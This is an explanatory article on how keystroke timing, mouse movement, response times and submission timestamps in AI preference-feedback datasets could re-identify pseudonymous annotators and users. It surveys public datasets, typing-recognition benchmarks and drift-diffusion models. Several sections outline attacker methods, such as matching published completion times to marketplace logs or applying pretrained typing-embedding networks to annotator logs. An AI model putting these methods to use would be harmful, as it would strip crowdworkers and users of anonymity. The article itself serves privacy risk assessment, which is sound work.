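# Can timing data in AI feedback re-identify anonymous annotators and users?

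## What feedback systems record and what "anonymous" means

Human feedback is a major part of training modern AI models. A developer shows people a prompt and two responses, asks which response is better, and uses many thousands of these choices to train a model towards what people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of these people are annotators, whom a company or research group pays or recruits to judge outputs. Others are users, who give feedback while using a product, for instance by voting between two chatbot answers. Their judgments are usually stored under a code or with no identity at all, but the software also records how they typed, how long each judgment took and when they worked.

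Such timing data may be enough to link records to one person, or even to a name. Researchers have tested typing rhythm as an identifier on more than 100,000 people, but those findings do not carry over to the time annotators spend on each judgment, which researchers have hardly tested.

### The path of one judgment

An annotator opens a task page, reads a prompt and two responses, picks one, and often says how strongly she prefers it. Some tasks also ask for a typed reason. When she submits, the software saves a preference record containing the prompt, the responses, the choice and whatever metadata the collector kept. The record then moves along a feedback pipeline from the collector to a vendor or client, then to the team that trains a model, and sometimes to the public.

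Real pipelines can involve more parties than that. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people on Prolific, a crowdwork marketplace. They sent them to a survey on Qualtrics and then to Dynabench, a research platform, to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. Three outside services had therefore handled part of each person's data before the results were published on GitHub and Hugging Face. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the 3,603 annotators for the Community Alignment dataset, in five countries, came through a labelling vendor. The vendor set hourly pay between $28 and $90 by education and country, so it had to know both facts about everyone it hired.

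### Timing data by precision

The most detailed timing data are key and mouse events, which software can log in milliseconds. A keyboard log records when each key is pressed and released, and a person's typing rhythm is called their keystroke dynamics. Annotation tools can also log coarser actions such as clicks. According to Potato's *Annotation History and Timestamps*, this open-source tool stores every labelling action with a user ID, a session ID and a time, and flags any action faster than 500 milliseconds. The flag is presumably meant to catch people who click without reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements during preference judgments, as they read a prompt and two responses. It found that they re-read a response in roughly half of all trials, and the data are public.

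Feedback systems can also record response time, the time from seeing an item to submitting a judgment on it, normally in seconds. Label Studio, a labelling tool from HumanSignal, exports it for every task as "lead_time". Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that a fast choice often signals a strong preference, which gives trainers a reason to want response times.

The last kind of timing data is the clock time of submission. It helps an attacker because it shows the dates and times when someone was working, and collectors often store it far more precisely than an attacker needs for this. A copy of the FastChat arena code, in a file named *gradio block arena anony*, logs each vote with the time to four decimal places of a second and the voter's IP address (the number that locates a device on the internet). The copy belongs to another project, so it does not prove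 what Arena, the voting site that FastChat was written for, stores on its own servers. Clock times can also reveal response times. If an annotator submits ten judgments in a row, the gaps between submissions approximate the time spent on each, even after the collector has deleted the response-time column.

An invented record, fuller than most real ones, puts these fields side by side:

| Field | Value | Mark | Comment |
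|---|---|---|---|
| Record ID | c-20418 | none | Points to the judgment only |
| Annotator ID | A113 | groups | Ties together everything A113 has judged |
| Country | Portugal | groups | Narrows the pool |
| Expertise | nursing | groups | Narrows it a good deal further |
| Prompt and responses | a question about a drug dose | may identify | Harmless if the collector wrote the prompt, risky if a user did |
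| Choice | B, slightly better | none | Says little alone |
| Typed reason | "B gives it in ml, which is how we chart it on the ward" | may identify | Both content and style are personal |
| Response time | 94.2 seconds | times | |
| Submitted at | 11 March 2026, 22:47:09 | times | Puts a nurse at a keyboard late on a Wednesday |
| Key events | press and release times for 54 characters | times | Collectors rarely publish these |
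| IP address | 203.0.113.24 | identifies | Collectors normally hold this back |

The feedback record contains no name, but the typed reason may help identify its writer more than is usually assumed. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats the way each annotator explains a label as a lasting personal trait that a model can learn, and warns that repeated behaviour may reflect demographic, cultural or ideological patterns.

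### Pseudonyms, matches and bits

"A113" is a pseudonym, a code that replaces a name but still groups one person's records, and data with such codes are pseudonymous. Data are anonymous only if nobody can connect them back to a person, and how much effort to assume someone would put into doing so is partly a legal question. Dataset makers use these words loosely. An "anonymized user ID" that stays the same across a person's conversations is a pseudonym. Some collectors leave out the code altogether. HelpSteer2, an open preference dataset, has no annotator IDs, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many other open preference datasets also withhold them. The paper had to use each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in.

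Linkage means showing that two records or accounts belong to the same person. An analyst who finds that A113 in one dataset is K07 in another has linked them, even if the analyst doesn't know who that person is. Re-identification goes further by connecting supposedly anonymous records to a particular real person. Auxiliary data is outside information that helps with this, such as a work log or a signed blog post.

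Matches can be tested by verification or identification. Verification compares two samples and decides whether they come from the same person. A stricter threshold accepts fewer false matches but rejects more true ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates are equal. Identification takes one sample and searches a pool for the person who produced it. Its usual score is rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the true person ranks first.

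EER and rank-1 accuracy are easy to confuse, but only rank-1 accuracy depends on the size of the pool. If a verification system with an EER of 5 percent compares one person's sample against a pool of 227 people, it will accept, on average, about 11 of the 226 others. Random guessing in the same pool gives a rank-1 accuracy of 0.4 percent, so a system that reached 20 percent would be wrong most of the time but still do far better than chance.

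Identifying information can be measured in bits. Singling out one person among N takes log2(N) bits, or about 7.8 bits for 227 people, and each bit halves the pool. Knowing that the target lives in a country shared by one annotator in eight provides 3 bits and leaves about 28 people. If response times reliably sorted annotators into four equal bands from fast to slow, knowing the target's band would provide 2 more bits and leave about 7 people. The bits add up this way only when the facts are independent. If the fast workers mostly live in one country, the two facts overlap and together provide less than 5 bits. The risk also varies from person to person, because a rare value provides more bits than a common one.

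### What the public datasets contain

The figure of 227 comes from MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons judged by Prolific crowdworkers, which Miranda (2024) announced for the research institute Ai2 in *Hybrid preferences*. Kaufmann and colleagues, who trained models on it, count 10,461 comparisons with four judgments each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. That averages about 184 judgments per person, a fairly long record under one ID. The dataset also includes the time spent on each judgment, and Kaufmann and colleagues used the annotator IDs to compare each person's times only with that person's other times. This makes MultiPref an obvious place to test whether response times identify people. However, the recorded time is only a rough measure of how long the choice itself took, because it covers the whole task, including separate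 ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and a written justification.

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, is a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Its 2023 release holds 33,000 conversations from April to June of that year, each with the full text, the vote, an anonymized user ID and a timestamp, according to *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* by LMSYS, which then ran the site. The conversations come from more than 13,000 users, or about two and a half each, so there is far less behaviour per person than in MultiPref, but the users wrote their own prompts. LMSYS tried to remove every conversation that contained personally identifiable information. The announcement also counts votes by unique IP address, so the platform had at least that information about voters and did not release it.

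The 2025 release has 140,000 conversations from mid-April to late July. LMArena lists among its key fields a vote ID, a session ID, the vote's position within the session and the whole conversation. This list of key fields includes no user ID or timestamp. The session ID still links votes, and LMArena assumes that the votes in one session generally come from a single user. About 70 percent of votes were the first in their session, but the longest session LMArena observed had 118 votes, so a session ID links very little for most people but a lot for a few heavy users.

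PRISM is the most detailed of the four, and its codebooks document every timing field. Kirk and colleagues derived each participant's code from the Prolific worker ID. They published the completion time of every survey and conversation to the second, durations in seconds, and each participant's age, gender, religion, ethnicity, education, country of birth and country of residence. The 1,500 surveys have 1,492 distinct completion times, so at least 1,484 participants have a unique time. Demographic fields alone are enough to single out some participants. For example, only one is in the region the codebook calls Oceania, which excludes Australia and New Zealand, and this entry alone supplies the roughly 10.6 bits needed to distinguish one person among 1,500.

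The PRISM team took more care than most. The consent form told participants that the release would be "pseudo-anonymised", and the terms of use forbid anyone to re-identify them. Software searched the texts for phone numbers and email addresses, and a person read the 167 participant-written passages it flagged and found no personal information. The check covered the text but not the times. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some risk of de-anonymisation remains.

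### Who could make the match

In security research, an "attacker" is anyone who might try to make such a match, whatever the motive. Feedback data has four potential attackers to consider, who see very different parts of it.

The platform has access to the most data. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers names, email addresses, IP addresses, device details, access times, how long someone stays on a page and whether they highlighted or copied a response. Its list of automatically collected data does not mention keystroke timing, although the category for activity on a page is broad enough to include it. Ordinary chatbots keep similar logs. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists the IP address and the date and time of each request, and Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists access times, pages viewed and links clicked. A platform does not need timing analysis to identify a logged-in user, but it becomes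 useful when someone votes without logging in or opens a second account.

A vendor or employer may see little of the judgments but typically knows each person's name, payment details and hours worked. PRISM's precise times matter here. Kirk and colleagues collected no IP addresses or contact details, so Prolific holds the link to a real identity. A marketplace that logs when each worker finishes a study could match its log to the published completion times without having to decode the participant IDs.

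AI developers and other recipients of feedback data see only what the collector shares. Arena's documents are hard to reconcile on what it shares. Arena promises in its *FAQ* that anything it shares publicly or with model providers is de-identified. But in its privacy policy, it reserves the right to disclose users' content "and other personal information" to AI developers, and to publish data that include personal information. The FAQ may describe Arena's actual practice and the policy the broadest sharing its lawyers wanted to allow, but users have no way to check. Many of these developers also run their own chatbots, so they have a second set of logs, with account names attached, to compare with the shared data.

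A member of the public has only the released files and whatever auxiliary data they can find, but that can be enough to identify someone. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) measured how often a few known moments of activity would single out a student in pseudonymous online study logs with times to the minute. In two datasets from BookRoll, a digital textbook reader, a few moments were usually enough. In much larger datasets, the share of students singled out stayed below 0.6 for Duolingo and 0.3 for EdNet. Study logs are not preference records, but a housemate or colleague who remembers which evenings somebody spent rating chatbot answers has similar information.

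## How typing rhythm and mouse movement identify a person

Researchers have linked keystroke timing to individual people more firmly than any other kind of timing data. Companies already sell typing recognition as a security check. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) lists a use closer to re-identifying annotators, where typing behaviour is matched to show that one person runs several unrelated accounts. The same method would work on two feedback accounts if someone had logged the keystrokes.

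A web page can easily log typing rhythm. Browsers ask for permission before letting a page use the camera, microphone or location, but not before passing on key presses, which shortcuts, text editors and search suggestions depend on. Each time a key goes down or comes up, the browser sends the page an event with the key and the time, and a few lines of code can store these events. A page receives only the keys typed into it, so a labelling tool cannot record an email that an annotator writes in another tab. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland collected the largest public typing datasets this way, from volunteers who opened a web page in their own browsers.

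Collectors rarely publish keystroke data, so the attacker in this section is usually the platform or vendor whose page logged the keystrokes, or a developer who received the logs.

### From key times to a vector

Suppose somebody types the word "and". The times below are invented, in milliseconds from the first press.

| Key | Pressed | Released | Hold time | Press to next press | Release to next press | Release to next release |
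|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 95 | 95 | 130 | 35 | 115 |
| n | 130 | 210 | 80 | 65 | −15 | 70 |
| d | 195 | 280 | 85 | | | |

Hold time is how long a key stays down. The last three columns are latencies between consecutive keys, called inter-press, inter-key and inter-release time. The inter-key time from n to d is negative because the typist pressed d before releasing n. Some models take the number and length of these overlaps as extra features. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fourth latency, from the first key's press to the second key's release.

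These measures overlap. The inter-press time is the first key's hold time plus the inter-key time (95 + 35 = 130), and the inter-release time is the inter-key time plus the second key's hold time (35 + 80 = 115). A text of n characters produces 2n recorded times and 2n − 1 independent intervals, which is 5 for "and" and 95 for a sentence of 48 characters. Most models receive all the latencies anyway, so they don't have to learn the sums.

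A simple matcher takes each interval in a new sample, subtracts the person's average for that interval, divides by how much the interval usually varies, and adds up the absolute values of the results. This works for a password because each interval always belongs to the same pair of keys. It fails when the two texts differ, as two typed reasons always will.

Current systems get around this with a neural network that turns the keystrokes from any text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Each keystroke becomes one row of input, containing its key code, hold time and latencies. A recurrent network, the older design, reads the rows in order, updates an internal state after each one, and outputs the vector at the end. Vectors in recent systems have 64 to 512 numbers.

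The network learns from examples what to put in the vector. *TypeNet* (2020), a widely used network of this kind, was trained on pairs of sequences. Let d be the Euclidean distance between the pair's two vectors. If one person typed both sequences, the training penalty is proportional to d², so the network learns to bring the vectors together. If two people typed them, the penalty is proportional to max(0, α − d)², which pushes the vectors apart until the distance between them reaches α. In the journal version of *TypeNet*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021) compared this rule with two others, including the triplet loss. That loss takes two sequences from one person and a third from someone else, and penalises the network unless the first sequence's vector is closer to the second's than to the third's by a set margin.

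To compare two samples after training, the software runs both through the network and measures the distance between the resulting vectors. A distance below the threshold counts as a match. If there are several known samples of a person, the software averages the distances to them, which reduces the effect of any one unusual sample.

The network can compare people who were not in its training data, so an attacker could train it on public typing data and then apply it to annotators' logs without any labelled examples from annotators. Some teams have published the code for their models, so the attacker would have to build little from scratch.

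### The Keystroke Verification Challenge

The largest test of the method is the Keystroke Verification Challenge, a benchmark to which research teams submit models. Stragapede and colleagues report that it covers over 185,000 people, although the four sets they list add up to 175,759. All the data come from the Aalto collections. Each volunteer read, memorised and typed 15 English sentences, one at a time, from a pool of 1,525. The sentences average about 48 characters, close to the length of the nurse's typed reason in the earlier invented record.

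The organisers measured error rates on 15,000 desktop typists and 5,000 mobile typists whom they had kept out of the training data. For each person, they used five sentences as known samples and compared them with that person's other ten sentences and with 20 sentences typed by other people, 10 of them by people of the same gender and age group. The false non-match rate is the share of true matches that the system misses at a given threshold. The best entry, from Nahuel González of the University of Buenos Aires, scored as follows.

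| Measure | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| EER, one threshold for everyone | 3.33% | 3.61% |
| False non-match rate at a 1% false match rate | 11.96% | 17.44% |
| False non-match rate at a 0.1% false match rate | 44.17% | 63.62% |
| EER, separate threshold for each person | 0.77% | 1.03% |
| Rank-1 accuracy | 98.04% | 96.11% |

Suppose a labelling tool had logged keystrokes from 227 annotators, the number in MultiPref, and its operator wanted to know who had typed one new sentence on a desktop keyboard. With five known sentences from each annotator, the 1 percent setting would cut the pool to a handful of candidates. About two of the 226 wrong people would pass, and the right person would pass 88 percent of the time. At the 0.1 percent setting, usually no wrong person would pass, but the system would miss the right one 44 percent of the time. Searches over much larger pools are harder,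 and a later section covers them.

The last two rows of the table overstate what an attacker could achieve. The organisers computed each person's best threshold from the same 30 scores on which they then measured the error, which an attacker who does not know the answers cannot do. The rank-1 search also included only 20 sentences from other people alongside each person's own.

Training methods matter a good deal. The organisers' own older models, TypeNet on desktop and a Transformer (a newer type of network) on mobile, had EERs of 6.76 and 9.45 percent on the same test, and the weakest entry was above 10 percent on both. González's model has two branches, one meant to catch short familiar key sequences and the other to follow the typist's rhythm over time. It also receives two artificial features that measure how far a typist departs from the general population. It was trained directly for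 a low EER with one threshold for everyone. *Type2Branch* (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024), the team's own paper on the model, reports a slightly lower desktop EER of 3.25 percent.

Deleting the text may not do much to hide who typed it. Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Keystroke Verification Challenge (KVC)*, replaced the key codes in the input to two older models with more timing features and found that performance remained acceptable. They did this to protect privacy, since key codes reveal what somebody wrote. But the result also means that a feedback log can still be used to identify its writer if the typed reason is removed and the key times are kept.

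Typing rhythm can also narrow a pool of candidates without identifying one person. Stragapede and colleagues cite studies that predict a typist's gender, age and native language from rhythm. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, a reliable guess at gender halves the number of candidates, which provides one bit of identifying information.

The conditions of the challenge favoured the models. Each volunteer typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device, and most were native English speakers in the United States who had chosen to visit an online typing site. Annotators, by contrast, work for weeks or months, sometimes on more than one machine, and many write in a second language.

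### Weeks later, or on another keyboard

Two 2026 studies measured the effect of a longer gap between the two samples. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used data from 85 people who typed the same 40 passwords four times in each weekly session for eight weeks. It tested four matchers, from the simple subtract-and-divide method to a Transformer, always on people who were not in the training data.

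When the known and new samples came from the same week, the EER ranged from 14.6 percent for the Transformer to 27.2 percent for a recurrent network modelled on TypeNet. When they were seven weeks apart, the range was 25.5 to 37.1 percent. On average, each week added 1.7 percentage points to the probability of a wrong decision. The Transformer's EER rose from 14.6 to 18.4 percent in the first week, about a third of its total increase.

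The starting error is weak evidence about feedback, because the passwords had only 6 to 12 characters and each training run used about 51 people, where the challenge had more than 100,000. The rise is better evidence, because error was higher at seven weeks than at the start for every matcher and in all five test groups. Some of the rise may be specific to passwords, though. Each participant typed each password up to 32 times, and Parkinson and colleagues list practice as a possible cause of the drift. People don't practise typing the reasons they give in feedback this way. On the other hand, the researchers reset the threshold for each gap, so a system with one fixed threshold could have had higher error than they report.

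The effect on an annotator depends on how far apart the samples were made. If the same person works under two annotator codes in the same month, an attacker can compare samples made only days apart and loses little accuracy. A user who returns under a new account after a long break is better protected, but the data end at eight weeks and can't support an estimate for a year.

In the fifth week of the same study, a national COVID-19 lockdown moved participants from university computers to their own at home, and the change added only about half a percentage point to the error. Switching physical keyboards may therefore not hinder an attacker much.

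Accuracy drops more when people switch between kinds of device. Kaluarachchi and colleagues took 114 people who had typed on both a phone and a tablet, split the typing into samples of 150 keystrokes, and tried to recognise each person on the tablet with the help of their phone data. Their system learns how a person's typing changes from phone to tablet, converts the phone samples accordingly, and trains a separate classifier for each person on the combined data. It reached an EER of 14.2 percent, compared with 27.0 percent without the conversion step and 24.7 and 35.0 percent for two earlier methods.

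That 14.2 percent came from samples about three times as long as the challenge sentences, and the system needed tablet samples already known to belong to the target. A company that wants to recognise its own customers can collect those when they sign up. An attacker trying to link an anonymous tablet account to a known phone user can't get them without having already made the link, so the error would presumably be higher. The study used only touchscreen devices, so it didn't test how well a laptop user can be recognised on a phone.

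### Copied sentences and composed feedback

Researchers distinguish fixed text, such as a password, from transcribed text, which the typist copies or memorises, and free text, which the typist makes up. The Aalto sentences are transcribed, but papers that use them, including the TypeNet paper, often call them free text. A result labelled "free text" therefore may not apply to writing that people compose themselves, such as annotators' reasons and users' prompts.

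*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) summarises studies in which writers pause for one to five seconds to plan, then type a clause in a burst with 100 to 200 milliseconds between keys. To distinguish composing from copying, Condrey correlates the difficulty of each piece of text with the length of the pause before it. The correlation is 0.35 to 0.55 for people composing and below 0.15 for people copying, because copying speed depends mainly on how fast the fingers move.

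The pauses people make while composing text could hurt or help an attacker. Long pauses depend on what somebody is writing, so the typing rhythm of two reasons by the same annotator will differ more than that of two copied sentences, and a model trained on copying has no such pauses in its training data. The short intervals within bursts come mostly from motor habit, which the challenge models already exploit. A person's way of pausing may also be distinctive, but Condrey built his system to detect whether a text was composed and did not test whether it could recognise the writer.

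The direct results on free text are good but small in scale. In *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2021), the best model had an EER of 3.86 percent when trained on one typing session and tested on another. A different network in the same comparison had an EER of 15.02 percent. The best model's EER is close to the challenge result and was measured across separate sessions, which the challenge did not have.

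The method can still work on short samples if the attacker has plenty of text the target is known to have typed. *Recurrent neural network-based user authentication for freely typed keystroke data* (2018) covers a hard case with 500 known keystrokes from the target and only 10 in the new sample, fewer than it takes to type "B is clearer". The best method had an equal error rate (EER) of at most 7 percent, while the other methods exceeded 20 percent. Error fell for every method as either sample grew.

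Typing rhythm identifies people less accurately when both of the samples being compared are short. *User Authentication on Remote Connections with Siamese Networks* cites an equal error rate of 4.8 percent for TypeNet on sequences of 50 keystrokes and notes that free-text systems perform much worse on shorter sequences.

Annotators and users differ most in how much typing they leave to analyze. If each written justification ran to 50 characters, a tool that logged keystrokes would have recorded more than 9,000 per MultiPref annotator on average. Few Chatbot Arena users, with two or three conversations each, would type that much.

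The free-text evidence is limited by small datasets. Among the main public keystroke databases listed by Stragapede and colleagues, the largest one classed purely as free text has 400 people, with about 200 keystrokes each. Another has about 125,000 keystrokes per person but covers only 103 people. By comparison, the Aalto desktop collection has 168,000 people. Condrey used a corpus of essays by 4,971 students, which would suit a larger test of identification on composed text.

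Some feedback involves hardly any typing. A user who pastes a prompt leaves only the keystrokes of the paste shortcut, and a phone keyboard's suggestion inserts a whole word with one tap. Dictation leaves no keystrokes while the person is speaking, as Condrey points out, though later typed corrections do. Many preference tasks require only a click. An attacker can learn little or nothing from typing rhythm in these cases, so estimating the risk in a real pipeline first requires knowing how much its annotators type.

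### Mouse movement

A task that only requires clicking still involves mouse movement. Browsers pass mouse positions to a page as freely as key presses, and each event has coordinates and a time. A model can calculate speed, direction and curvature from these, much as it calculates latencies from key times.

Li, Devlen and Hou (2026), in *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, turn the movement into a picture so that they can reuse networks trained on ordinary images. They cut each recording into segments of 125 movements. In one version, they draw the path of the cursor. In the other, they fill a square grid in which the cell at row i and column j holds the distance between the cursor's positions at moments i and j. They then add speed or velocity to the picture, which improved the results in general. The grid with timing and screen position usually did best. Its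 EERs were:

| Dataset | EER |
|---|---|
| DFL | 0.59% |
| TWOS | 4.94% |
| Balabit, first test set | 5.21% |
| ChaoShen | 6.16% |
| Balabit, second test set | 12.70% |

Figures for mouse recognition range from under 1 to nearly 13 percent, so quoting any one of them would be misleading. Single segments of movement were too weak to be useful, so Li and colleagues combined the scores of several segments before deciding. An attacker would therefore need more than one short movement, such as moving the cursor to a button.

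Models given the cursor's position on the screen generally beat those given only the shape of its movement. Li and colleagues calculated that position by scaling each recording by the user's estimated screen size. The models may therefore have identified people partly by their monitor or the layout of their programs. Those cues would still help link two accounts used at the same desk, but they would stop helping when the person changed computers, and they would help little in a pool of annotators who all see the same task page.

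Much shorter recordings can be enough when the movement is intense. *BEACON* (2026) contains mouse data from people playing first-person shooting games, and models identified the player from 10 seconds of movement more than half the time. The mice reported their position over 500 times a second, and skilled players aim in distinctive ways. A web page usually receives positions only about 60 times a second on an ordinary monitor, and an annotator reading two answers may leave the mouse still for a minute at a time. Neither study involved anything like a preference task, so they show that mouse movement can identify people, but not that it does so in preference tasks.

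### What PreferRead records about its annotators

The closest thing to a public test bed is PreferRead, a mouse-tracking dataset that de Langis and colleagues built from preference judgments. They recruited 300 people on Prolific, and each judged 10 pairs of responses. The page blurred all text except around the cursor, so people had to move the mouse to read. The software recorded when the cursor entered and left each character, and de Langis and colleagues added up the time spent on each character to get a reading time for each word. They discarded pauses shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than four seconds.

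Annotators spent a little over 300 milliseconds per word on the responses and skipped roughly 40 percent of the words, mostly near the end. In 18 percent of trials they went back and forth between the two responses. With 300 to 350 words per trial, each person left reading times for about 1,900 words.

Most annotators re-read in some of their trials and few in all or none, and de Langis and colleagues interpret the spread as differences in personal strategy. On its own, the number of trials with re-reading is a weak identifier. It can take only 11 values, from 0 to 10, which gives at most 3.5 bits, but singling out one person among 300 takes 8.2. Reading speed, the share of words skipped and the order of reading would each add information, but fast readers probably skip more words too, so some of that information would overlap.

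De Langis and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that mouse-tracking data may reveal who the participants are, but they did not test this, and it is unclear whether anybody has since. A simple test would split each annotator's 10 trials into two halves and measure how often a model matches the halves correctly among 300 people. A score well above the 0.3 percent expected from guessing would show that reading behaviour can link preference records.

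Li and colleagues' models could not be applied to PreferRead unchanged, because they use pictures that need screen coordinates, while PreferRead records timings by character and word. PreferRead's blurred page also makes people move the mouse far more than they normally would, so identifying people from its data would overstate the risk in ordinary labelling tools that log only movements and clicks. Failing to identify them would not rule out the risk either, because the dataset has only 10 trials per person, all from one sitting.

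## What the time spent on each judgment reveals

A response time is a single number, so it reveals much less about an annotator than typing and mouse logs, which can hold hundreds of events for every judgment. Collectors have a better reason to keep response times, though, because trainers hope to use them as a sign of preference strength. This use relies on a psychological model of choice, and some of the model's parameters describe the annotator.

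### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model goes back to a 1978 paper on memory by Roger Ratcliff, and psychologists now use it for many kinds of two-way choice. In this model, an annotator comparing responses A and B gathers noisy evidence over time. Her running total starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. After τ seconds the total is

E(τ) = vτ + B(τ)

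Here v is the drift, which equals the difference between what A and B are worth to her, and B(τ) is random motion with an average of zero and a variance of τ. She chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary at +b, and B if it reaches a lower one at −b. Her decision time is how long the total takes to get there. Two formulas follow:

Probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

Average decision time = (b / v) × tanh(bv), or b² when v is 0

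The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 as its input grows. The table gives results for two annotators with different boundaries, and times are in the model's units.

| Drift v | Chooses A (b = 1) | Average time (b = 1) | Chooses A (b = 2) | Average time (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 99.97% | 1.00 |
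| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | almost 100% | 0.50 |

Annotators answer faster when their preferences are stronger, and their response times keep changing after their choices have almost stopped changing. When the first annotator's drift doubles from 2 to 4, her average time halves, but her share of A choices rises only from 98 percent to nearly 100 percent, a difference that a trainer with a handful of judgments would not notice.

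Ordinary preference training uses only the choices. Its standard tool, the Bradley–Terry model, has the same formula for the probability of choosing A, so it can learn only the product of b and v. With response times, a trainer can also estimate v / b, the strength of the preference on a scale set by the annotator's boundary. This ratio equals the average choice, counting A as +1 and B as −1, divided by the average decision time.

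### Training on choices and times together

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. Their choices reveal little about their taste, but they skip some products faster than others. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, a learning system that used both choices and response times made fewer mistakes in finding a person's favourite option than one that used choices alone. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak.

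The division needs average times, and most comparisons in preference data have only a few judgments each. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training rule that tolerates poor estimates of them. A simple rule would minimise the average of (Y − r·t)², where Y is the choice, r is the difference in reward the model is learning and t is the estimated average time. Any error in t then feeds straight into r. Their rule minimises the average of

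(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

where T is the observed time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of r, learned from choices alone. If t is too high, r·t rises and (T − t)·r₀ falls by nearly the same amount, so most of the error cancels. They prove that, for linear rewards, the error of choice-only training grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, while theirs grows only polynomially. The experiments confirm the mathematics but not the psychology. Even in the test on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 text-to-image examples, the researchers generated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model.

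Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, wanted a model that could predict a new person's next choice from a few of their earlier judgments, without retraining. They prove that choices alone can leave a simplified transformer with an error that more examples do not remove, and that adding response times removes it. Their real data came from 42 people, who each made between 60 and 200 choices between pairs of foods. Given 16 example judgments from unseen participants, a GPT-2 model predicted 63.1 percent of choices correctly without response times and 70.5 percent with them. With only four examples, accuracy rose from 58.1 to 60.5 percent.

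This result matters for privacy because a model that predicts someone's choices better has learned more about their tastes, which can help to identify them. Timing data could therefore strengthen a match even if nobody uses speed itself to identify people. However, Sun and colleagues grouped several participants as one new "type" of person, so they did not measure how much timing data improves the profile of a single participant.

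### The average preference of anonymous labellers

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that response times and anonymity are compatible. It considers a pool of labellers with different tastes, each of whom may judge only one comparison. The goal is to estimate the average of their preferences, counting strength as well as direction. The paper shows that choices alone cannot generally recover this average, however many are collected.

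An invented pool of ten people shows why. Eight prefer A slightly, with a drift of 0.5, and two prefer B strongly, with a drift of −4. If all ten have a boundary of 1, A wins about 58 percent of the votes, so a trainer who sees only votes would pick A. But the average drift is (8 × 0.5 − 2 × 4) / 10 = −0.4, so B is worth more to the group as a whole.

Echenique and colleagues correct for this by giving faster votes more weight. They derive the exact weight for any time and boundary, and prove that the expected weighted average of the votes equals the average drift. With a boundary of 1, a vote after 0.25 units of time gets a weight of 3, one after 0.5 units gets about 1, and one after a full unit gets about 0.16. The two people who feel strongly about B answer after 0.25 units on average, so their votes count for much more.

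The formula needs the boundary, which nobody observes. The paper estimates it from the fastest answers in the pool, since very short times are likely only if the boundary is close. It also proves that the formula's result approaches the true average as the pool grows, even if each person gives only one judgment.

They also tested the method on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They ignored the participants' identities and compared the estimate with the average of the 98 individual preference profiles. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method reached about 0.998, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, because the estimates from choices alone were already close.

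They conclude that response times "require zero user tracking or identification", and recommend recording them in future data collection. This is true of their method, which never uses a labeller's code, but not every file with response times is anonymous, because collectors may store the times next to annotator codes. They also say that standard preference datasets do not yet log response times, though MultiPref and PRISM both publish how long people took.

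### The annotator in the response time

Echenique and colleagues assume that all labellers share one boundary. In the table above, the two annotators differ only in their boundary, which accounts for the whole difference in their speed. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* interprets the boundary as caution. A person with a high boundary wants more evidence, so they answer more slowly and more consistently.

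Anyone who has both choices and times under one code can estimate an annotator's caution. Suppose two annotators each choose A 88 percent of the time on a set of similar comparisons, but one averages 0.76 units of time and the other 3.05. Their choices alone don't distinguish them, since 88 percent implies that bv = 1 for both. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, the average choice is 0.76, and dividing it by the average time gives v / b, which is 1 for the first annotator and 0.25 for the second. The first therefore has a boundary of 1 and a drift of 1, and the second a boundary of 2 and a drift of 0.5. Trainers can use this arithmetic to measure preference strength, and an attacker can use it to measure caution. The attacker's estimate would be less exact in practice because annotators rarely judge many comparisons of equal difficulty. The attacker would have to estimate the drift some other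 way, for instance with a reward model trained on everyone's choices.

Besides decision time, the software records the time people spend taking in the question and responding, which psychologists call non-decision time. Models often treat non-decision time as constant for each person, which makes it another possible personal trait, but Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks it may also depend on the text. When responses are long, much of the recorded time is reading. In PreferRead, the mouse-tracking dataset, reading took annotators close to a minute per trial. The blurred page probably slowed them, but even on an ordinary page, reading speed may affect response time more than caution does.

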